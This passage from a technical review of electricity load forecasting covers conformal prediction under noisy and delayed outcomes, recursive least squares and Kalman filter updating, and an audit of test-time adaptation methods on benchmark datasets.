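The average of these corrected reports is the true miss rate. At p = 5%, a reported miss counts as 1.056 and a reported hit as −0.056.

To estimate p, the method occasionally issues a test interval that contains either every possible value or none. The true result is then known in advance, so any report that differs from it is wrong. For a 90% target, nine in ten test intervals contain every value and one in ten is empty, which keeps the overall miss rate at the 10% target. If wrong reports are independent, the remaining coverage error tends to zero as the numbers of forecasts and tests both grow.

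Tests of both remedies used 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a 90% coverage target. With wrong reports, the ordinary method's coverage rose towards 100% and its prediction sets grew towards the full list of classes. Filtering reduced this excess but did not remove it. Active compensation with 50 tests kept coverage close to 90% at every rate of wrong reports tried.

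They also predicted the aesthetic scores of 15,557 photographs, which are numerical, like a utility's outcomes. Half of all reports were wrong, and in the main test the wrong reports came in runs that averaged 200 forecasts. Such runs are closer to the errors of a faulty meter, which tends to stay faulty, than independent errors are. Active compensation ran one test at the start of each block and assumed that reports stayed right or wrong until the next test. Coverage stayed near 90% when tests were frequent and rose above it when they were rare.

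In all these experiments, hits and misses were switched at random, regardless of the interval. A utility's wrong reports mostly come from its meter, and test intervals cannot detect those errors because even a very noisy reading falls inside an interval that contains everything and outside an empty one. The tests can detect only faults in the link that carries the reports.

A utility with a second, more accurate meter could use it to count false misses and false hits on a sample of hours, then adjust the online method's target without changing the method itself. If 5% of hits are reported as misses and 5% of misses as hits, the target for reported misses should be 5% + 10% × 0.9 = 14% to get a true miss rate of 10%. For the meter with noise variance 0.5, an interval of ±1.645 contains true demand 90% of the time and the noisy reading about 82% of the time, so the target should be 82% coverage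 of the readings. Overestimating the noise is as harmful here as in the variance correction.

### Corrections designed for classification

Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, correct the outcome itself instead of the report. They assume that with a known probability ε, a label is replaced by one drawn at random from all K classes. A noisy error score is then a mixture of the clean score and the score of a random class. The second part is easy to calculate, because the model gives a score to every class. Their robust pinball loss subtracts it:

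robust loss = [loss on the noisy label − ε × average loss over all K classes] / (1 − ε)

On average, the robust loss equals the ordinary pinball loss on the clean label, so an online method that uses it moves the threshold in the right direction on average. The coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of forecasts T halves it. On ImageNet, a large image collection, with 15% of labels replaced and a 90% target, the ordinary method missed its target by 8.4 percentage points and listed an average of 171 classes per image. With the robust loss, it missed by 0.2 points and listed an average of 13.

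Xi and colleagues tested only classification. Clarkson and colleagues' correction for contaminated data is also for classification, and so is the correction that Sesia, Wang and Tong developed for calibration with a fixed set of labels in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2024).

To use the robust loss on demand forecasts, a utility would have to replace the average over classes with an average over the values a wrong reading might take. It can do this if a software fault sometimes records a neighbouring substation's load, because the neighbour's past readings provide the distribution of those values. This does not work for ordinary meter noise, which shifts each reading slightly rather than replacing it with another value, so the variance correction is the better choice for that noise.

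## Adjusting intervals online when outcomes arrive late

An interval calibrated on a fixed set of past errors keeps the same width when a sensor fault begins. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the width as outcomes arrive. This section covers outcomes that are correct but late, by at least a day for a day-ahead forecast.

### The update rule

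ACI keeps a working miss rate, αₜ, which starts at the target α. For each forecast, the utility would:

1. Set the limits so that a share αₜ of the recent forecast errors would fall outside them.
2. Record err = 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval (a miss) and err = 0 if it falls inside (a hit).
3. Change the working miss rate to αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − err), where γ is a step size chosen in advance.

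With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a hit adds 0.002 to the working rate and a miss subtracts 0.018, so nine hits cancel one miss. The table shows six forecasts whose past errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

| Forecast | Working miss rate | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.645 | Inside |
| 2 | 0.102 | ±1.635 | Inside |
| 3 | 0.104 | ±1.626 | Outside |
| 4 | 0.086 | ±1.717 | Outside |
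| 5 | 0.068 | ±1.825 | Inside |
| 6 | 0.070 | ±1.812 | |

Six misses in a row would lower the rate from 0.1 to −0.008. It would then take five hits to bring the rate back above zero. While the rate is below zero, the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss. If the rate rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses.

### What the long-run guarantee covers

Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

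average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T.

The working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so for any data the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the working rate starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the number of misses is between 0.1T − 46 and 0.1T + 6. Coverage over a year of hourly forecasts is therefore between 89.9% and 90.5%.

The guarantee is much weaker for a single day. *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) points out that the same sum applies to any stretch of forecasts, so the number of misses beyond the expected 10% equals the fall in the working rate divided by γ. If the day starts with a rate of 0.1, the intervals can miss in up to 8 of the 24 hours, which is 67% coverage. If a quiet spell has raised the rate to 0.2, they can miss in up to 13. With γ = 0.001, they could miss in all 24 hours and the rate would fall by only about 0.02.

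ACI also doesn't guarantee coverage during the hours when a fault is present. If a loose connection corrupts the readings in scattered single hours, 2% of the total, the intervals could miss in every one of those hours, cover 91.8% of the others, and still have long-run coverage of about 90%.

A utility whose data carry quality flags can keep a second working rate for forecasts made from flagged inputs. With 175 flagged hours a year and γ = 0.02, the bound allows at most 23 misses in those hours in the first year, for coverage of at least 87%. ACI may have to issue infinitely wide intervals to reach that coverage, and the method does not help with faults that go unflagged.

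### A day-ahead forecast waits a day for each correction

The rule above needs each outcome before the next forecast. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied the version for a horizon of τ steps:

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With τ = 5, the interval for time 6 depends on the result at time 1, the interval for time 11 on the result at time 6, and so on. The intervals for times 2, 7 and 12 form a separate chain. The delayed rule therefore consists of τ interleaved ordinary ACI sequences, each updating once every τ steps.

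For day-ahead forecasts at 15-minute resolution, τ is 96, and each quarter-hour of the day has its own sequence. If a sensor feeding the forecaster fails at 08:00 on Monday, the first interval the utility can adjust in response is the one for 08:00 on Tuesday, because it has already issued all the earlier ones. A reporting lag of one hour increases the delay to 100 steps, or 25 hours.

The first correction is also small. One miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.082, which widens the interval from ±1.645 to ±1.739. If the fault moves every forecast by two standard deviations, the original interval covers only 36% of outcomes. It then takes about a dozen updates, on average, to bring the working rate down to 0.01, where the interval is ±2.58 and covers 72%. The time this takes depends on the horizon:

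| Forecast | Time between updates | Time for 12 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes ahead | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| 4 hours ahead | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Day ahead | 1 day | 12 days |
| Week ahead | 1 week | 12 weeks |

These times assume a fixed set of past errors. El Halabi and Brandt instead use a rolling window, which adds a new error at every step and so responds sooner. With a window of 500 errors at 15-minute resolution, a tenth of the window comes from the faulty period after 12.5 hours. By then the upper limit has moved from 1.645 to about 2.26, which raises coverage to about 60%. But those limits apply to forecasts for the next day, so the improvement starts 36.5 hours after the fault.

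If the fault lasts only six hours, the correction arrives when the sensor is working again, so the utility is short of reserves on Monday morning and holds too many on Tuesday morning.

The delay also weakens the long-run guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt prove that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

τ × [max(α₁, 1 − α₁)/γ + 1] / T

when every sequence starts at α₁. With τ = 96 and the same α and γ as before, this is about 13 percentage points after a year of quarter-hours, and it takes more than 12 years to fall to one point. Nearly all of that allowance is for intervals that cover too much. By the sum given earlier, misses can exceed 10% by only about 1.6 points over the year.

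Separate sequences for each time of day can help because ordinary ACI can reach 90% coverage overall while covering far too few outcomes at some hours and too many at others. Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured this on hourly electricity demand with two simple forecasters in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*. Coverage at a given clock hour differed from 90% by an average of 6.1 points with one forecaster and 5.3 with the other, compared with about 1.3 and 1.2 expected by chance. Giving more weight to past errors from similar clock hours cut the average differences to 3.2 and 1.7 points.

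When outcomes arrive exactly one day late, each clock time gets its own long-run guarantee without any weighting. An extra reporting lag of an hour removes these separate guarantees, because each sequence of updates then moves an hour later each day. The utility can restore them by holding each outcome until the same clock time comes round again, which increases the delay to two days.

### How long the errors stay informative

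A late outcome is useful only if the conditions that produced the error still hold. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the errors, L, which is the number of steps after which their correlation has fallen to about 37%. If each error has a correlation φ with the one before, then

L = −1 / ln φ and r = τ / L,

and the correlation that remains after the delay is e⁻ʳ. For φ = 0.95, L is 19.5 steps, or about five hours at 15-minute resolution. An hour-ahead forecast then has r = 0.2, and the newest known error still has a correlation of 0.81 with the one to come. For a day-ahead forecast r is 4.9 and the correlation is below 0.01.

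They tested the ratio r on simulated forecast errors, usually in runs of 7,000 steps, with delays of 1 to 40 steps. They scored each method by the width of its 90% intervals plus 20 times the distance by which outcomes fell outside them, so lower scores are better. If r matters more than the delay, errors with short and long memories should score alike at the same r. The table shows how much less the scores varied at equal r than at equal delay.

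| Simulated errors | Reduction in scatter |
|---|---|
| Each error depends on the last (autoregressive) | 79% |
| Calm and volatile spells (GARCH) | 46% |
| Two regimes with different spreads | 27% |
| Two regimes with different averages and spreads | 10% |
| Two regimes with different averages | 9% |

For autoregressive errors, the ratio r predicted performance well. When r was below 1, the delayed method usually scored better than the 4.15 it achieved on independent errors. At φ = 0.99 and a delay of one step, it scored about 2.3, although part of that gain came from coverage of only 83% to 86%. When r was above 1, this advantage disappeared, and the smallest step sizes were mostly the best. For independent errors, the delay made no difference, and raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 made the score about 7% worse.

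When the volatility or the regime changed, the ratio r was a weaker guide to the overall score but a good guide to whether to scale tomorrow's interval by today's volatility. Scaling generally helped when r was below 1, and with the most persistent volatility it did harm once r reached about 1. A wind operator that widens tomorrow's intervals because the wind is erratic today can therefore expect a benefit only if erratic spells last longer than the delay. The simulations used the true volatility, which a utility would have to estimate.

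Late outcomes can do little to correct a well-fitted forecaster. In the autoregressive demand example, forecast errors come entirely from random changes after the forecast is issued, so they are unrelated to any error already known at that point. Errors that persist for longer than the delay must come from a poor fit, a changed process or a fault.

Online adjustment therefore suits slow drift much better than short faults. If outcomes arrive a day late, an input sensor offset that grows over several weeks is still there when the intervals adjust, but a three-hour sensor freeze is already over.

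El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden jumps in the errors, which are closer to what happens when a sensor fails or is replaced. After the average error jumped by one standard deviation, they measured how long coverage over the last 100 steps stayed below 89%. With a window of 250 past errors, coverage stayed below that level for 99 steps at a delay of 1 and 178 at a delay of 40. With a window of 100 errors, it did so for 79 and 128 steps, because the old errors left the window sooner. When the spread of the errors jumped, coverage usually recovered faster with the longer window.

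For a jump of four standard deviations, a longer delay made coverage fall further but not for longer (131 steps at a delay of 5, 114 at a delay of 40). The researchers picked the best γ for each delay after seeing the results, and it was larger for the longest delays, but a utility has to choose γ beforehand. The researchers' analysis suggests setting γ to the square root of twice the average change over the delay in the working rate that would give exact coverage. If that rate typically moves by 0.0002 in a day, γ should be 0.02, and if it moves by 0.005, γ should be 0.1.

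### Other methods for several horizons

A simpler design keeps one sequence per horizon and applies every late result to the newest working rate. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) include this version in the software package *conformalForecast* and note that nobody has established a long-run guarantee for it beyond one step ahead.

A single sequence of updates can overshoot. Suppose the day-ahead forecast has the two-standard-deviation fault, a fixed set of past errors and γ = 0.02. During the first day, 96 results arrive from intervals issued before the fault, and about 64% of them are misses. Each result lowers the rate by about 0.011 on average, so the rate is near −0.9 by the end of the day. The intervals become infinitely wide within hours and stay that way for about five days. Dividing γ by 96 prevents this, but the rate then falls by only 0.011 in the first day, the same as with interleaved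 sequences. The single sequence is still less erratic than the interleaved ones because it averages over the whole day.

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, apply the same idea to the weather forecasts that load models take as inputs. Their method adds a margin to both ends of the weather model's own interval. When a forecast is verified, the method raises the latest margin if the outcome fell outside the interval and lowers it if the outcome fell inside. They prove that coverage converges to the target if the weather variable is bounded.

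In a test on five-day temperature and rainfall forecasts from three AI weather models for 2022 to 2024, the correction brought average coverage within one percentage point of its target in days. The guarantee does not extend to extreme days, when a utility's costliest hours occur. On days above the 95th percentile for the place and date, the original intervals covered fewer outcomes than usual, and the correction narrowed the gap on average but did not close it.

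Conformal PID control, named after the controllers common in industry, adjusts the width itself instead of the miss rate. The distance from the forecast to each limit is the sum of three parts:

- a tracker, which rises after each miss and falls slightly after each hit;
- an integrator, which adds up all the misses beyond the target so far and pushes harder as they accumulate;
- an optional forecast of the next error, made from past errors.

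*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) calculates a 90% interval of ±549 MW for day-ahead demand in New England. With a step of 10 MW, the tracker would add 9 MW to the 549 MW after a miss and subtract 1 MW after a hit. The third part can forecast the sign of the error, so it can move the whole interval up or down to follow an offset, whereas ACI with symmetric limits can only widen it. Wang and Girolimetto report that the long-run guarantee holds separately at each horizon if the errors are bounded and the integrator is strong enough, and that coverage approaches the target more slowly at longer horizons.

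The AcMCP method replaces the third part with a model of how errors at different horizons are related. Forecasts issued at noon for 15:00 and 16:00 both miss any unexpected changes between noon and 15:00, so their errors tend to have the same sign. AcMCP predicts the one-step error, uses it to predict the two-step error, and so on. This gives no benefit with a perfectly fitted forecaster, because the errors known at noon are unrelated to those later changes.

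Wang and Girolimetto compared these methods on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026. They centred the intervals on AEMO's price forecasts, which come without intervals. The table gives average widths of 90% intervals and the same kind of score as before, in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Method | Width, 15 min ahead | Score | Width, 60 min ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
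| Quantiles of the last two days' errors | 38.4 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 118.2 |
| ACI, one sequence per horizon | 38.2 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 128.9 |
| Conformal PID | 26.2 | 44.8 | 81.2 | 147.3 |
| AcMCP | 34.7 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 121.4 |

Coverage was between 88.6% and 90.7% in every case shown. PID used the last known error as its forecast of the next one, which worked very well when that error was 15 minutes old and badly when it was an hour old. AcMCP had the narrowest intervals at 60 minutes, but plain quantiles of recent errors scored better. The test covers one month of prices, which jump far more than demand does, and horizons of at most an hour.

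Infinite intervals also occur in practice. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) tests several online methods on 2,000 half-hours of demand in New South Wales from the 1990s. DtACI, which combines several ACI sequences with different step sizes, had a median width of 0.530, close to the 0.524 of a PID tracker on its own. But at least one DtACI interval was unbounded, which made its average width infinite. Its longest run of misses was six, compared with one for the tracker. A utility using ACI therefore needs a fallback width for when the rule returns no finite limit.

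### Tests on load forecasts

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, examined errors in New York's day-ahead load forecasts. They calibrated on one block of data and applied the result to the data that followed, without online updates. Overall coverage was close to 90%, and the average interval length was within 2% of a hindsight estimate of the ideal length.

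An overall average can hide a year of poor coverage, but delayed ACI would limit how far coverage could fall. With a separate sequence for each hour of the day, each starting the year at 0.1, and γ = 0.02, coverage over a year cannot fall below about 88.4%. New York's errors have long memory: their correlations die away too slowly for any single value of L to describe them. Today's error therefore partly predicts tomorrow's, which favours online adjustment even with a day's delay.

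Control methods have kept coverage close to target in other markets. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reports that Jensen and colleagues used the tracker and integrator together on European day-ahead prices, raising coverage from about 74% to the 80% target. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reports coverage of 89.9% to 90.0% for conformal PID on electricity demand in Ordos, China, from September 2025 to January 2026. Combining several PID controllers narrowed the intervals by 1.7% to 3.3%.

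*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* also tests a simple correction on its data-centre load, which rose in mid-May. The correction shifts each forecast quantile by the matching quantile of the errors from the past 14 days. It uses only errors whose outcomes had arrived by the time of the forecast and, where possible, only those from similar workload conditions. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals in August and September. The TCN is a neural network that reads the previous 24 hours of data.

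| Horizon | LightGBM | LightGBM, corrected | TCN | TCN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82.4% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| 4 hours | 73.9% | 87.9% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| 24 hours | 63.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% |

The correction recovered most of LightGBM's lost coverage. It barely improved the TCN's coverage and widened its day-ahead intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kW. The TCN's input history already contained the new level of use, so its forecasts could reflect the change without waiting for late outcomes. The test began more than two months after the rise, so it does not measure how quickly the correction would have responded in May.

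A reserve held all day must cover the day's largest shortfall, so good coverage at each hour is not enough to size it. Treating the 24 hourly errors as independent gave a reserve of 9.43 kW, which load exceeded on 3.3% of forecasts, against a target of 10%. Simulating days that followed the pattern of past errors across the hours reduced the reserve to 7.59 kW, which load exceeded on 7.6% of forecasts. This lowered the total cost of reserves and shortfalls by 10.6%.

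### Coverage within each day

Sanchela and Anand argue that operators need reliable intervals over each 24-hour window, and they modified ACI to provide them. The modified method, LACI, gives more weight to misses that occur when coverage over the previous 24 hours is poor. In a simulation with sudden jumps in noise, ACI covered 70% to 72% of outcomes in the 180 steps after three of the jumps. LACI covered 86%, with intervals 26% to 38% wider. Both used γ = 0.001, at which ACI adjusts intervals very little within a day, so a larger γ might have closed much of the gap in coverage.

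Another test used one-step-ahead forecasts on nine series of wind, solar and hydropower output. On average, ACI reached 90% coverage in 61% of the 24-hour windows and LACI in 72%. LACI's intervals were 4% to 57% wider, and its overall coverage was mostly 92% to 94%, compared with about 90% for ACI.

The higher overall coverage may explain the whole improvement. A 24-hour window reaches 90% coverage only if it has at most two misses. If misses were independent, a calibrated 90% interval would do so in 56% of windows, and a 93% interval in 77%. Real misses cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but compared with them, ACI's 61% is not a sign of failure. A fairer test would compare LACI with ACI intervals widened to the same average coverage.

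Opoku and Banahene first reported that their method gave intervals 28% narrower than ACI's on household electricity demand and 42% narrower on hourly temperature. They later found that they had centred their intervals on the previous hour's value and ACI's on the value 24 hours earlier. When both methods used the same centre, the difference in width fell to 0.0% for electricity and 0.9% for temperature.

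Whether better coverage within the day is worth the extra width depends on the costs of coverage shortfalls and wider intervals. Sanchela and Anand assumed a cost of €200 per unit of coverage shortfall and €0.10 per unit of interval width. LACI was the cheapest method on six of the eight series they costed. At one wind area in south-western Germany, it cost about €17,700, compared with €31,500 for ACI. At an Indian solar plant, where the intervals are hundreds of units wide, DtACI was cheaper than LACI, at about €452,000 compared with €539,000. A utility can make the same comparison with its own costs of reserves and shortfalls.

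## Updating the forecaster while it is running

Online updating changes the forecaster, anywhere from one number to the whole model. Adjusting only the interval online leaves the forecast unchanged. If demand has permanently fallen 5%, a wider interval can cover the outcomes again, but the utility then pays for the extra reserve every day.

| Method | What changes | Number of values | When |
|---|---|---|---|
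| Output correction | An amount added to each forecast | 1 to 4 per step of the horizon | After each outcome |
| Coefficient filter | Multipliers on the parts of a fitted model | About 10 | After each outcome |
| Adapter | A small module attached to a frozen network | About 4,000 to 11,000 | After one or more outcomes |
| Gradient updates | All the weights of the network | Up to a million or more | After each outcome |
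| Retraining | Everything, from the archive | All | On a schedule, or when errors rise |

A few outcomes are enough to estimate one offset but not a million weights. Small corrections such as an offset therefore adapt sooner than updates to all the weights, but they cannot learn a new daily pattern.

Retraining is the usual practice, but it works badly during a sudden change. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) tested three kinds of network on Portugal's day-ahead load. The best in 2019 was N-BEATS, with a MAPE of 2.00%. The networks were then retrained with an extra year of data and tested on 2020. Errors rose in spring and summer, most of all for N-BEATS and the LSTM. The TCN was less accurate in 2019, but its accuracy fell much less during the lockdown. The paper recommends N-BEATS only to operators who monitor errors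 automatically and retrain when they rise.

### Recursive least squares

Recursive least squares (RLS) refits a linear model after every outcome without going back to the archive. It stores a list of weights w and a matrix P, which measures how uncertain the weights still are. Take an outcome y and the inputs x that the model had when it made the forecast:

1. Calculate the error, e = y − wᵀx.
2. Calculate the gain, g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx).
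3. Change the weights to w + ge.
4. Change P to (P − gxᵀP) / λ.

The forgetting factor λ is at most 1. An outcome n steps old counts λⁿ times as much as the newest one, so the memory is roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.

The simplest output correction takes only the constant 1 as input and estimates the original forecaster's error. Its gain settles at 1 − λ. If the forecaster suddenly starts forecasting 50 MW too low, a correction with λ = 0.99 adds 32 MW after 100 outcomes and 48 MW after 300.

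A shorter memory responds faster but lets more noise through. If the forecaster's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 300 MW, the correction has a standard deviation of 21 MW at λ = 0.99 and 69 MW at λ = 0.9.

Step 4 creates a hazard when an input sensor gets stuck at one value. Many correctors use the difference between the latest reading and the daily average, which becomes zero after a day of identical readings. The outcomes then provide no information about that input's weight, but step 4 still divides the weight's part of P by λ every hour. At λ = 0.99, that part grows about 1,400-fold in a month. For an input that normally varies by about 1, the gain on the first good reading would be about 0.93 instead of 0.01, so a single outcome could change the weight drastically.

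*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) limits this growth by capping the average of P's diagonal at 10. Without the cap, one filter's squared error on electricity data rose from about 6 to about 50 million. Even with the cap, some filters with intermediate forgetting factors had squared errors in the thousands on the electricity data. The cap also would not reduce the gain of 0.93 in the example, but skipping the update while the input is frozen would.

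### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter also updates a linear model after each outcome, but it distinguishes two causes of forecast error. The outcome may contain noise with variance σ², or the coefficients θ may have changed since the last step by a random amount with covariance Q. Let f be the model's inputs and P the uncertainty in the coefficients.

1. Forecast θᵀf. The variance of the forecast error is fᵀPf + σ².
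2. When the outcome y arrives, calculate the gain, K = Pf / (fᵀPf + σ²).
3. Change the coefficients to θ + K(y − θᵀf).
4. Change P to P − KfᵀP + Q.

Recursive least squares (RLS) and the Kalman filter can both update a forecaster's parameters as new measurements arrive. Both track P, the estimated covariance of the errors in those parameters. At each update, RLS divides P by a forgetting factor λ, set slightly below 1, while the Kalman filter adds a process noise covariance Q. Without these adjustments, P would shrink toward zero and new measurements would stop changing the model.

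With one coefficient and f = 1, the gain is P / (P + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. If P and σ² are both 1, the gain is 0.5, and a reading 20 MW above the forecast raises the estimate by 10 MW. If P stays at 1 and σ² is 9, the gain is 0.1, and the same reading raises the estimate by 2 MW.

The difference in gain is smaller over many steps, because a noisier meter also increases the uncertainty in the filter's coefficients. With Q = 0.01, the gain settles at 0.095 for a noise variance of 1 and at 0.033 for a variance of 9. After a sudden change in demand, the filter needs about 10 outcomes in the first case and 30 in the second to make 63% of the adjustment. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025) describes the ratio of Q to the noise variance σ² as crucial to the filter.

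A utility can give every outcome its own σ². A reading from a poor backup meter gets a large σ². Setting σ² to infinity makes the gain zero, so the filter ignores the reading. But a large σ² protects only against noise. A meter offset that lasts for months looks like a change in the coefficients, so the filter absorbs it into them at any finite σ², and a larger σ² only slows this down.

### Load forecasting since the 2020 lockdowns

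The French utility EDF forecasts mainly with generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each influence, such as temperature or time of year. Their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) in France was usually about 1%, but it rose to about 5% in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) kept the shape of every curve in the GAM and used a Kalman filter to adjust a multiplier on each. They trained the GAM on data up to August 2019 and used measured temperatures, so the errors below exclude weather forecast errors. The last two columns split the crisis at 15 April.

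| Method | Before lockdown | First month | To 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, never updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with a correction from its recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Multipliers refitted to all past data equally | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Multipliers refitted with more weight on recent data | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, reset at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
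| Gradient updates to all the curves | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Refitting the multipliers to all past data hardly helped, because eight years of normal demand outweighed a few weeks of lockdown. Retraining a neural network on its full archive would have much the same weakness.

The reset improved the filter more than any other single change. The researchers raised Q for one step, on 16 March 2020, which made the filter give its old multipliers almost no weight. They knew the date and cause of the change, information that was not available to the filter. French outcomes still did not help on the first day. Over the first two days, the GAM's root-mean-square error was 3,005 MW without updates and 2,674 MW with the reset filter, compared with 1,984 MW for a version that copied the changes already seen in Italy, which had locked down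 a week earlier.

de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, extended the method to a small neural network. They froze every layer except the last and ran the Kalman filter on the last layer's weights, with the ten outputs of the layer before it as the inputs f. The competition required forecasts 16 to 40 hours ahead for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW, from 18 January to 16 February 2021. Their winning entry combined several adapted models. A simple output correction was also valuable, cutting the error of the network without a filter by 57% in that period.

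Viking is a filter used in load forecasting that estimates the observation noise variance σ² and the state noise covariance Q from the data as it runs. It can therefore adapt faster during a crisis without anyone specifying when the crisis began. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) used Viking and two simpler Kalman filters on French load in the 2022 energy crisis. Viking needs more computing than simpler filters, but still not much. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) reports 215 seconds for Viking on French load and 1.7 seconds for the simplest filter.

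Viking is still used to forecast the French national load. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) ran one adaptive GAM on each of three weather forecasts and averaged the results. The root-mean-square error a day ahead was 1,085 MW in 2023 and 961 MW in 2024, about 2% and 4% lower than with the best single weather forecast. For shorter horizons, they add a fixed share of the latest known error to the forecast, which matters most a few hours ahead.

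This version of Viking holds the observation noise variance σ² constant and adjusts only the state noise covariance Q. That suits a national total from well-maintained meters. With a single failing meter, the filter could respond to larger errors only by raising Q, so it would probably follow the readings more closely as they became noisier.

Filters of this kind remain competitive with neural networks. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) forecasts load two days ahead with a linear model on summaries of the recent load curve, and updates the model with a separate Kalman filter for each half-hour of the day. The model was about as accurate as a deep network trained on the same data, and the models fitted to that load series clearly beat Chronos-2 used without further training. The study again used measured temperatures rather than forecast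 ones.

### An audit with realistic delays

Machine-learning researchers have developed a parallel set of methods called test-time adaptation. Most leave the trained network frozen and use gradient steps to adjust a small adapter around it. Fentazi and colleagues audited four such methods in October 2026, using the developers' code and PatchTST networks. TAFAS adjusts the network's input and output, and PETSA does the same with fewer parameters. COSA adjusts only the output. DynaTTA adjusts the input and makes larger updates when the incoming data have shifted more.

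Many earlier tests updated the model after each step with all the actual values that its latest forecast was predicting. In a 24-step forecast, 23 of those values are still in the future, and the next forecast has to predict them. The audit gave the model the actual values only after the full horizon had passed, and in further tests after two or four times that long.

Two of the five datasets came from electricity transformers (ETTm1, recorded every 15 minutes, and ETTh2, recorded every hour). The other three were weather measurements, the hourly consumption of 321 electricity customers, and readings from 862 road sensors. Each network was trained on the first part of the record, and the last 70% served as the live test. The researchers added two correctors that use RLS instead of gradient steps. The RLS bank takes the median of several filters. ELF-mix blends a linear forecaster with the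 frozen network, giving more weight to whichever has had smaller recent errors. The table shows mean squared errors at the shortest realistic delay.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.84 | 2.574 |
| Repeat yesterday | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen network | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
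| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
| ELF-mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |
| RLS bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

All four published methods improved on the frozen network on ETTm1, though PETSA's gain was statistically significant in only one of three training runs. The frozen network was less accurate there than a forecast that repeats yesterday's values, and DynaTTA was the only one of the four methods to beat that forecast.

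On the other four datasets, the largest significant gain was TAFAS's 0.5% on traffic, and it became a loss at longer delays. On each of these datasets, at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse. On the electricity data, the closest of the five datasets to a utility's own, all four methods did worse than the frozen network, by 1% for TAFAS and 39% for PETSA.

Longer delays made updating more harmful on ETTh2, where the data drift most. With outcomes four horizons old, COSA's error rose to 2.130 and the RLS bank's to 1.746, against 1.373 for the frozen network. ELF-mix's error rose from 1.065 at the shortest delay to 1.333, but it stayed below the frozen network's because ELF-mix gave the frozen network more weight as its own linear forecaster got worse. As the delay grew, the best learning rate fell and the best forgetting factor rose, so a utility with late outcomes should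 update more slowly.

Tests that let updates use future outcomes make forecasts look much more accurate than they would be in operation. A corrector that adds a running average of past errors had an error of 0.63 on ETTh2 with access to future outcomes and 1.32 without it, an increase of 110%. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, updated three neural networks both ways and found that errors were 107% higher on average without future outcomes.

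*Think Before You Forecast* (Liang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for TAFAS and DynaTTA in a broader comparison. TAFAS beat the frozen network in 166 of 432 combinations of dataset, network, horizon and random starting point, and DynaTTA did so in 112.

Training the network well mattered more than any of these updates. Fentazi and colleagues trained PatchTST with two different recipes, and without updates its error on the electricity data was 119.6 with one and 4.76 with the other. An operator with a poor forecaster should therefore try training it better before adding an adapter. However, the audit covers only one deep network design and one forecast horizon, 24 steps.

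### Why choosing the recently best filter fails

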